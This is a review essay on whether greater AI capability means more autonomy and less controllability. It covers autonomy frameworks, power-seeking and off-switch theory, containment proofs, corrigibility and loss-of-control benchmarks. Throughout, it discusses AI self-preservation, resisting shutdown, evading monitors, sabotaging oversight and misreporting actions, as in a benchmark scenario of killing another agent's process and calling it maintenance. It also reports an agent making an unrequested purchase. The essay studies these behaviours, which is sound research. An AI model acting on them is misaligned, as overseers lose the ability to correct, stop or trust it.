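The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is compared with people who know both languages. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging because they did worse at most other tasks. They rated each system by what it could do, whether or not anyone used it that way. For instance, they judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be Expert, but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people did not know how to write good prompts for it.

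"Levels of AGI" uses a second scale for autonomy, which describes how a person and an AI divide the work. Beside each level, it lists how capable an AI will probably need to be for people to use it successfully at that level.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and the AI handles routine parts | Possible with Emerging Narrow AI, likely with Competent Narrow AI |
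| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Possible with Competent Narrow AI, likely with Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Possible with Emerging AGI, likely with Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Possible with Exceptional Narrow AI, likely with Expert AGI |
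| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Likely with Exceptional AGI or ASI |

Morris and colleagues write that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Stockfish has the highest possible performance rating, yet a chess player who trains with it uses it as a collaborator, two levels below full autonomy. The owner of a car that can drive itself anywhere may still want to drive it manually, perhaps to teach a teenager, for pleasure, or because bad weather has blocked the sensors.

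On this account, greater capability lets a system work well with more autonomy. People can always give full control to a system that isn't good enough for it, and the table is a guide to when that will turn out badly. Even this weaker relationship between capability and autonomy depends on the task. General systems are better at some tasks than others, so an Emerging AGI may be good enough to do one job with little help long before it can do the same elsewhere.

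Morris and colleagues also state that the autonomy levels "are correlated with the Levels of AGI". Their only evidence is the table itself, in which higher autonomy generally requires higher capability, and its thresholds are their own predictions. They give no measurements of how people use AI systems. Their top level includes more than autonomy, since they assume that a fully autonomous AI can act in line with people's wishes and consult them when appropriate. Acting in line with people's wishes is a propensity, and a system could outperform 99% of skilled adults without having it.

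### One agent, five roles for its user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They use "AI agent" to mean software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. They define an agent's level of autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer.

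To show that an agent's autonomy can be chosen separately from its capability, they imagine the same agent at all five levels of autonomy. At every level, the agent has the same model and can use a computer's windows and menus, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user makes the same request each time, for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

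At level 1 the user is the operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, completes lines of code, and summarises a report when the user clicks a button. At level 2 the user and agent collaborate. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses data. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the agent does the research and consults the user about which topics to pursue and which sources to trust. The user can pause it and ask for changes but can no longer do the work directly.

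At level 4 the user only approves. The agent chooses its own sources and datasets, and asks the user when it needs a password or approval for the report's format. At level 5 the agent writes the whole report, finding ways around any obstacle, while the user watches a log and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, their term for an agent's access to tools, which corresponds roughly to its action surface. An agent that runs in the background all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency, while one that has dozens of tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

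The five versions of the research assistant are sketches, so they show that a developer could build such agents but not how well each would work. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will agree to everything without reading it, and that a badly aligned agent could take advantage of this. Such an agent would be at level 4 by design but close to level 5 in practice.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by how much of a program's course the model decides. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's text. At successive levels, the model chooses between two branches of the program, which tool to use, and whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. A few lines of ordinary code separate these levels, and a programmer can use the same lines with a weak model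 or a strong one. The weak model would be just as autonomous, though it would probably go off track sooner.

Capability and autonomy are harder to separate when someone tries to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and they outline a test. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise, the testers repeat the tasks with a little more user involvement each time until it passes. But a more capable agent will need less help with the same tasks, so this procedure would give it a higher autonomy rating. It would also give a low rating both to an agent that cannot work alone and to one whose developer has told it to wait for approval. A test of autonomy as a design decision would have to check whether the agent asks the user when its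 design requires it to, including on tasks it could easily finish alone.

### Capability as a ceiling on permission

Companies that use agents have to decide how much autonomy to allow each one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this at the oil company ExxonMobil. It rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. A C1 system recognises patterns or returns a result when someone calls it, a C3 agent completes tasks that people define, and a C5 agent could run an entire operation. At A1, a person operates the system manually for each small task. At A2, the agent advises but does not act. At A3, it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't supervise each step, and at A5 they only set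 policy.

An agent's capability rating caps the autonomy it is permitted, so a C3 agent may operate at A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider lower levels. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

When a user asks one of the company's agents to find and fix gaps in the data from drilling sensors, a supervising program passes the request to more specialised agents. One looks for missing data, another reads the logs to find out what went wrong, and another starts a repair job. Each of these agents alone would rate only C3. Together they break a goal down into steps and carry them out, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. It fell short of C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

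The rating made A4 the highest permission available. At that level the agent would start repair jobs without supervision, and the company was not prepared to accept the risk that a bad repair could corrupt data that depend on the repaired records. The reviewers therefore chose A3, where a person approves the important actions and can reverse them, and the company can check the results against reliable data. They noted that A2, where the agent recommends repairs and people carry them out, would also have been reasonable, and that the company could switch between A2 and A3 without rating the agent's capability again.

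A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2). The company often has no independent way to check the system's conclusions, and nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well.

In this framework, the maximum permitted autonomy rises with capability, while the minimum stays at A1. Capability limits autonomy only because the company has made that a rule, and a careless company could let a C1 system run unattended. In both of ExxonMobil's examples, the agent is allowed one level less autonomy than the maximum, so the more capable agent also has more autonomy. If every company did the same, capability would predict autonomy very well, even though people had chosen the level of autonomy each time.

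### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should stop short of full autonomy because risks to people grow as users give up more control. That advice assumes that developers can keep choosing to limit autonomy. The independent writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that they would find this difficult. Branwen was responding to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions and make predictions but leave every action to a person. Such tools would supposedly provide the benefits of advanced AI without the danger.

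Branwen argues on economic grounds that having a person approve and carry out every action slows the system down and costs money, so a firm that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. The advantage grows as the technology improves. Suppose an agent takes one minute over each step and a person takes four minutes to check it. Removing the check makes the work five times as fast. If a better model needs only six seconds for the same step, removing the check makes the work 41 times as fast, because the check was taking up nearly all of the time.

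Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own actions can decide which data to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up, while one that passively receives data cannot. If so, autonomy and capability rise together partly because autonomy increases capability.

Developments since then support this second argument, as the leading models now search the web, run code and use other software to solve problems. But the argument mainly supports giving a system more actions to choose from, and such a system can still need permission for the important ones. A research agent that makes fifty searches on its own and then asks before it sends an email keeps most of the benefit. Branwen therefore makes a stronger case against tools that never act than against agents that sometimes have to ask.

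The economic argument is the more serious challenge to Feng and colleagues. They show that a developer can build a capable agent that keeps its user involved, but Branwen asks whether such an agent would survive in the market. Both may be right, because each developer can be free to choose how autonomous its agent is even if competition makes the overall outcome predictable.

How predictably competition leads to autonomy depends on how much harm mistakes do. Armed forces compete as fiercely as companies, and many of them have automated their defences against attacks that leave no time to think. Yet the US military underused automatic take-off and landing, although it would have saved money. ExxonMobil presumably wants to save its engineers' time, but a wrong decision about a well could cost more than that time is worth. Competition pushes hardest towards autonomy where speed matters and errors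 do little harm or are easy to reverse.

### How much autonomy users grant

Programming is work of that kind, since programmers can usually test an agent's code and restore an earlier version. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. Half of the time, the agent worked for less than about a minute before it stopped. The longest 0.1% of work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

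The agent's autonomy also varied with the user's experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. Two people using the same model can therefore give it different amounts of autonomy.

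The comparison is weakened by the possibility that people who dislike giving an agent much autonomy stop using it early, leaving more trusting people among the experienced users. It also covers only one company's customers over a few months. During that time the models improved and the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew, as we would expect if capability predicted autonomy on average. But those stretches could also have grown without any improvement in the models, as people got used to them.

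## Does greater capability make a system harder to control?

A user who lets a programming agent work alone for forty minutes can usually still withdraw that autonomy by pressing a key. Many researchers fear that people could not stop a far more capable system when necessary, because it could prevent them from doing so or because they could no longer tell when they should. Both are fears of losing control, a term people often leave undefined.

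### What people need in order to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. This concept of control is broader than controllability because it starts from what people want rather than from the machine. In one example, a farmer has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

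Control in this sense has four requirements, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a delivery company. The company must be able to set goals and replace those that fail, such as a planned route when bad weather closes the road. It needs a control loop, in which it repeatedly finds out what is happening, decides what to do and does it. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the drivers' goals must fit the company's goals wherever the two meet, so a driver can want to learn the guitar as long as he practises after work.

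An AI system's capability matters most for requisite variety, the requirement that overseers have a response to each way the system can upset their plans. A system that can do more things can upset those plans in more ways, so its overseers need more responses. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will actually do, given its rules and settings. Overseers can therefore keep up with a very capable system by restricting what it does, but this often makes it less useful. For example, a driver who may never leave the planned route is easy to manage but can't take a detour when the road is closed.

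On this account, greater capability makes control harder, all else being equal. But weak systems can also cause people to lose control. When courts receive large amounts of fake evidence made with AI, judges become less able to establish what happened, even though no AI system has gained any power over them. Capability therefore does not determine how much control people have in this broad sense.

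*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a narrower idea, interruptibility, which is closer to controllability. It requires that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. A very capable agent might find a way to tamper with its off switch, but whether it would try depends on its goals.

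### Which goals a capable system might have

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012), now the standard view of how goals relate to capability, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant planner could apply its skill equally well to curing malaria or to cornering the market in rare stamps. The qualifier "more or less" allows for combinations that make no sense, such as a thermostat that pursues justice.

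The thesis concerns only what is possible. If it is true, capability does not fix goals, but more capable systems might still have better or worse goals on average. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, offers some reason to expect better ones. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would consider giving everyone alive tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad argues that systems with this much moral understanding are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. That is plausible when the risk is that a system misunderstands the goal, but a system can also understand a value without acting on it, as a con artist understands honesty.

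Even a system with a harmless goal might be hard to stop. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, later made the same point with the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Bostrom argued more generally that certain intermediate aims, such as survival and gathering resources, would help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

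If both of Bostrom's theses are true, people cannot assume that a clever system will have good goals, or that a system with innocent goals will let them switch it off. Capability gives such a system the means to resist. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational system would try to take over the world only if it had a realistic chance of success. A weak system could then obey people even if it had the same goals as a strong system that would try to take over. If that is right, years of obedience from weaker systems would be poor evidence that their successors would obey.

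### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently.

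They define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent has no choice, so its reward averages 1/2 per step. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. The room therefore gives it more power than shutdown does.

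The theorems also show that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards, reassign them to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each action. In a simplified case, an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, including "off", each with a different reward. "Off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, an agent that cares about its long-run reward does best by avoiding shutdown. With a thousand possible final states, only one assignment in a thousand would favour "off".

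These results rest on several assumptions:

- There is a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which means it never makes a mistake in pursuing its reward.
- The environment is symmetrical enough that one set of options contains a copy of another.
- Shutdown is a dead end.
- Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally.

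Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide some information from the agent and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold anyway, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Every agent in the original model is optimal, as a stand-in for a highly intelligent one, so the theorems cannot show that the incentive to avoid shutdown grows with capability. One could argue that a more capable agent can reach more states, which would shrink the share of goals that favour "off", but that argument goes beyond the theorems.

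The weakest assumption is that every arrangement of rewards counts equally. Designers do not choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad objects that knowing what an agent would do if someone reshuffled its rewards reveals little about what it will do with the rewards it has. Similarly, most rearrangements of the letters in a cookbook are gibberish, but a buyer learns nothing from this about the cookbooks in the shop.

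Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave that way, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and the original result is little evidence of what they would do either.

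Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent might find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank to get it. This is a good reply to arguments about human extinction, but it matters less for controllability, because people can lose control of a system long before that point. An agent that delays its own shutdown without telling anyone, so that it can finish a spreadsheet, is not fully controllable even if it has no larger goals.

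*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids counting by stating conditions under which an agent has reason to weaken people's power to override it. The agent must treat its goal as settled and expect that an override would not usefully correct either the goal or its own mistakes. Caring about people does not remove this incentive, because a caring agent could make an override less likely without harming anybody, for example by sending its overseers reassuring reports. The obvious solution is to build an agent that expects people's corrections to be useful.

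### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent of this kind. A robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing its human overseer; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain whether the action would.

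Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch enabled, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

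Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. A more confident robot demands a more reliable human:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The robot waits if *e* is below |
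|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

With these payoffs, the robot waits as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action turning out well and some to it turning out badly. Their example at the other extreme is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has information about what it should do that the toddler lacks.

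Deference therefore depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's accuracy, and capability can affect both. A more capable robot may predict people's wishes better, which makes it more confident. Its plans may also become harder to check, which makes the human less accurate. Both changes give the robot less reason to defer, until it has roughly as little reason to defer to the adults overseeing it as to a toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that when the robot has more actions to choose from, making it defer loses more of the value it could have produced.

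Neither change is inevitable. A robot can be excellent at engineering and still be unsure what its owner wants, and a capable robot might explain its plans well enough that people judge them more accurately. Even a confident robot can have good reason to ask first if its action might be disastrous. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 but −100 otherwise. Acting at once is then worth 4.5, and waiting for a person with error rate *e* is worth 9.5 − 14.5*e*. The robot therefore waits for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, compared with 5% when the possible loss was only 10.

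The probability in the table is also only the robot's own estimate. A weak robot that is 99% sure it is right will ignore its overseer even if it is wrong half the time, while a much stronger robot with an accurate sense of its own limits would defer. Capability therefore does not determine controllability even in this very simple game, because overconfidence can make a weak system hard to correct.

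The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to benefit the human. If the robot has some other fixed goal, it learns nothing from the human's decision about whether the action is worthwhile, and waiting is never better than its best alternative. The game also covers only a single decision, with the human as the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from another source, and then decide for itself.

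### What the halting problem rules out

Whatever a superintelligence's incentives, people might still be able to contain it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove that containment is impossible. They relied on Turing's discovery that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

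The proof assumes that there is a perfect harm checker, which can examine any program and report correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, harms people. This new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing showed that nothing can do this, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would harm people and allowing it otherwise, which would require such a checker.

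The proof is correct but covers less than the title suggests. As the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), it applies only to arbitrary programs. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer for all of them, but not a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe, including many harmless ones. It also does not show that any particular AI system is impossible to check.

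Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison to "busy beavers" illustrates the difference. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and no general method can identify them. When the paper was written, about 40 difficult cases among programs with five working states were still unclassified. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases of that size and proved that no program could beat the known champion, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

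The argument also has little to do with intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, but a laptop with enough memory can do that too. If the proof showed that nobody can control a superintelligence, it would show the same about laptops. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a related result, Rice's theorem, makes it impossible to determine in general whether a program is superintelligent. If such results ruled out containment, they would also rule out a single capability scale.

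More practically, they argue that engineers can prove only fairly restricted programs safe, such as those that schedule trains. A system meant to deal with epidemics and poverty would take in information about the whole world, and no available method could verify that it was safe. This is a serious difficulty, but it is a claim about current engineering, which can change, rather than a theorem.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, collects arguments from many fields and concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". People do not fully control cars or power stations either, and they accept a small risk of failure. A stricter standard makes sense if one failure could be irreversible, but then the conclusion depends on how much damage a system could do as well as on how capable it is. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, also argues that an AI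 can be dangerous without being general if it surpasses people in "a few strategic domains". If so, people could lose control of a system with a modest overall score, and its specific abilities would matter more than that score.

### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, makes a broader case that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. He argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He then gives three reasons why people could not do this with a superintelligence.

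Greater capability could make a system harder to control partly because control puts people in conflict with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Aguirre expects whatever restrictions people start with to fail. This assumes that the system has a reason to resist, which the convergence argument was meant to establish, and that superior strategy can overcome any disadvantage. Stockfish beats every human when both sides have all their pieces, but with only a king it could never checkmate a beginner. Control may therefore depend on whether people could keep such a large advantage over a superintelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that they should try, because the immediate danger comes from a system's control over critical infrastructure rather than from its intelligence. But it accepts that its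 measures could not stop a system that bypassed them before anyone responded and then acted immediately.

Aguirre's next argument applies even to a perfectly loyal system. He compares people to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of her company's rate. For each day she works, her employees work fifty, so they have moved on to new problems before she finishes reading a report. He also imagines a new AGI devoted to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left detailed notes and can answer one question a week, so the AGI has to make most decisions by itself. The AGI might look after the fern very well, but the fern would hardly be in control. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the fern's control loop is far too slow, and the fern may no longer be able to change the AGI's goals.

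A slow executive could still use spending limits, automatic alarms and rules about which decisions must wait for her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that effective control does not require a person to approve every action, as long as people have enough information and time, and a workable way to step in. Operators can also pause a computer, which nobody can do to a real company's employees. Pausing gives up some of the speed that made the system attractive, but it means the difference in speed is partly the operators' choice. The analogy is strongest when rules written in advance do not fit the situation and the decision cannot wait.

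Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition between developers and the pressure to delegate would make careful control unlikely even if it were possible. He concedes that people might in theory control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified parts and expanded its capability gradually, though this would require reversing current priorities almost completely. With that concession, he is predicting that the superintelligence that developers are likely to build will be uncontrollable, but his argument no longer establishes that capability sets an upper limit on controllability.

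### Capability without an agent

Most of these arguments concern agents that pursue goals in the world. Some researchers therefore propose building systems that are extremely capable but are not agents, or that act only within narrow limits. For example, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Operator, an AI agent that could use websites, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen. If its settings had allowed it only to report back, it would have returned a list, without the model being any less capable.

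Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considered four designs for much more powerful systems. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for orders. A tool is ordinary software with no goals of its own. An oracle and a sovereign could be equally intelligent, but people would have far more opportunities to block the oracle's advice than the sovereign's actions. But Bostrom warned that an oracle might manipulate the people who read its answers, and that a tool with a powerful enough search for solutions might find a plan whose danger its users would not recognise. Alfonseca and colleagues also worry about oracles, because any communication with a contained superintelligence carries some risk.

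In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence had to be a single system. He described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text, designing a component or testing another service. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing better AI, without any of them having long-term goals. The main objection is that a collection can behave in ways that its parts do not. ExxonMobil's data-repair agents, for example, could do more together than any could alone. Someone who connects enough services and gives them a broad objective may build an agent without intending to.

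*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Its developers would train it to understand the world rather than to act in it or please its users. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would not have to be right every time, unlike Alfonseca's perfect checker.

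A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code could automate this. A predictor's safety therefore depends on who can use it and what they connect it to, and on whether training can produce a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. Nobody has yet shown that training can do this at the level of a superintelligence.

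Another approach is to keep the agent but make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposes training AI to defer to human control as its only objective, because any other goal, even a kind one such as making the world better, could give it a reason to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility the most paradoxical requirement, because a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. This is not a contradiction under the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, including deference. The hard part is instilling that goal reliably and checking that the system has it, because a system that was only pretending would give the same answers.

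If any of these designs works, a system can be both superintelligent and controllable, and capability does not limit control in the way Yampolskiy and Aguirre fear. More capable systems might still tend to be harder to control if developers prefer to build agents. Branwen argues that systems become more intelligent by choosing their own actions. If so, building agents would be the easiest way to get the most capable systems, so developers would probably prefer them, and the resulting systems would be hard to stop.

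## Do control failures in current models follow their capability?

If greater capability makes AI systems harder to control, current models might already show the trend. Researchers cannot safely test this by letting a system escape, so they count smaller failures, such as cheating on a task or misleading a monitor, and check whether more capable models fail more often.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind. They suspected that many supposed safety benchmarks actually measured capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models by each model's position on the main component of twelve ordinary benchmarks, much like the general capability factor described earlier. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher results always meaning a safer model. A negative correlation would mean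 that more capable models tended to be less safe.

Scores on two popular tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, rose closely with a model's capability score. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These correlations were about as strong as those between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks, which averaged 0.68. The computing power used to train a model predicted both results as well as the capability score did. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be unrelated to capability.

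These correlations do not show that capable models are easier to control. People like competent answers, so a model can do better on both tests simply by being more competent. Ren and colleagues complained that a company could train a larger model and advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". To find out whether capability predicts controllability, researchers need tests in which a model has the chance to do something its overseers don't want.

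### A score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, 2026) based such tests on an idea from criminology. A burglary requires someone who wants to steal, has the skill to break in and faces no effective guard. They argue that an AI system likewise escapes control only if it has a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the similar trio of means, motive and opportunity.

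They divided these three factors into 13 aspects:

- **Motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)
- **Capability:** autonomy (here the ability to work for long periods without help, not the permission to), skill at cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
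- **Evasion:** awareness of being monitored, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of oversight

Huang and colleagues measured the 13 aspects with 29 tasks. For one test of self-preservation, they found dilemmas that a model always resolved in the same way, added a threat to its survival if it made its usual choice, and counted how often it switched. Each task produced a score between 0 and 1. They averaged the scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages:

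loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.14, the product of the three. Training that halved its motive score would halve the overall score, and a model that could not evade monitoring at all would score zero however capable it was. The 13 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The scores are not probabilities, and they look small partly because they are products of fractions. A model with 0.55 on every factor would score 0.17.

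Huang and colleagues ran the models through 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 variations each, to check whether the score predicted anything. In one, an agent runs short of memory on a shared computer. It can shut down another agent's program to get more, then describe the shutdown as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and an older model, GPT-4.1, detected nothing wrong when it reviewed the record afterwards.

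Across the 13 models, the correlation between the loss-of-control score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 70% of the variation between models. When Huang and colleagues treated every combination of model and scenario separately, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score was therefore a good guide to how often a model failed on average, but a much rougher guide to what it would do in a particular scenario.

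Larger models tended to have higher loss-of-control scores, but among the strongest models the scores did not follow capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, mostly because it scored higher on evasion. Most models were good at recognising when they were being monitored, with an average awareness score of 0.71. The averages were much lower for hiding abilities (0.18) and sabotaging oversight (0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of monitoring but much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to act against it.

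Some evidence also suggested that greater capability worsens behaviour. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, and switching it on generally made them more capable, especially at working alone. It also raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%. Each model was compared with itself, so differences between companies' training cannot explain the increase. But the largest increase was in favouring AI over people, which matters less than self-preservation for stopping a system. Part of the motive score is also questionable, because one of the two curiosity tests counts how often a model asks for clarification of an ambiguous request, whereas in the off-switch game a robot that checks with its overseer is the controllable one.

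### Capability on both sides of the correlation

The loss-of-control score alone cannot show that capable models are harder to control, because capability is one of the numbers that Huang and colleagues multiply to get it. If all the models had equal scores for motive and evasion, their ranking by loss of control would be identical to their ranking by capability. Capability also affects the failure rates, because an agent that tries to do harm but is too incompetent to finish does not count as a failure, so weak models can look well controlled. A cleaner test would leave capability out of the score and count attempts as well as successes.

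The high correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same aspects that the tests measure. Each scenario combines one aspect of each factor, such as a particular motive with cyber skills and deception. Similarly, an athlete's times in swimming, cycling and running will predict her result in a triathlon, but they are a poor guide to how well she would row. A real loss of control might depend on something that none of the 13 aspects covers.

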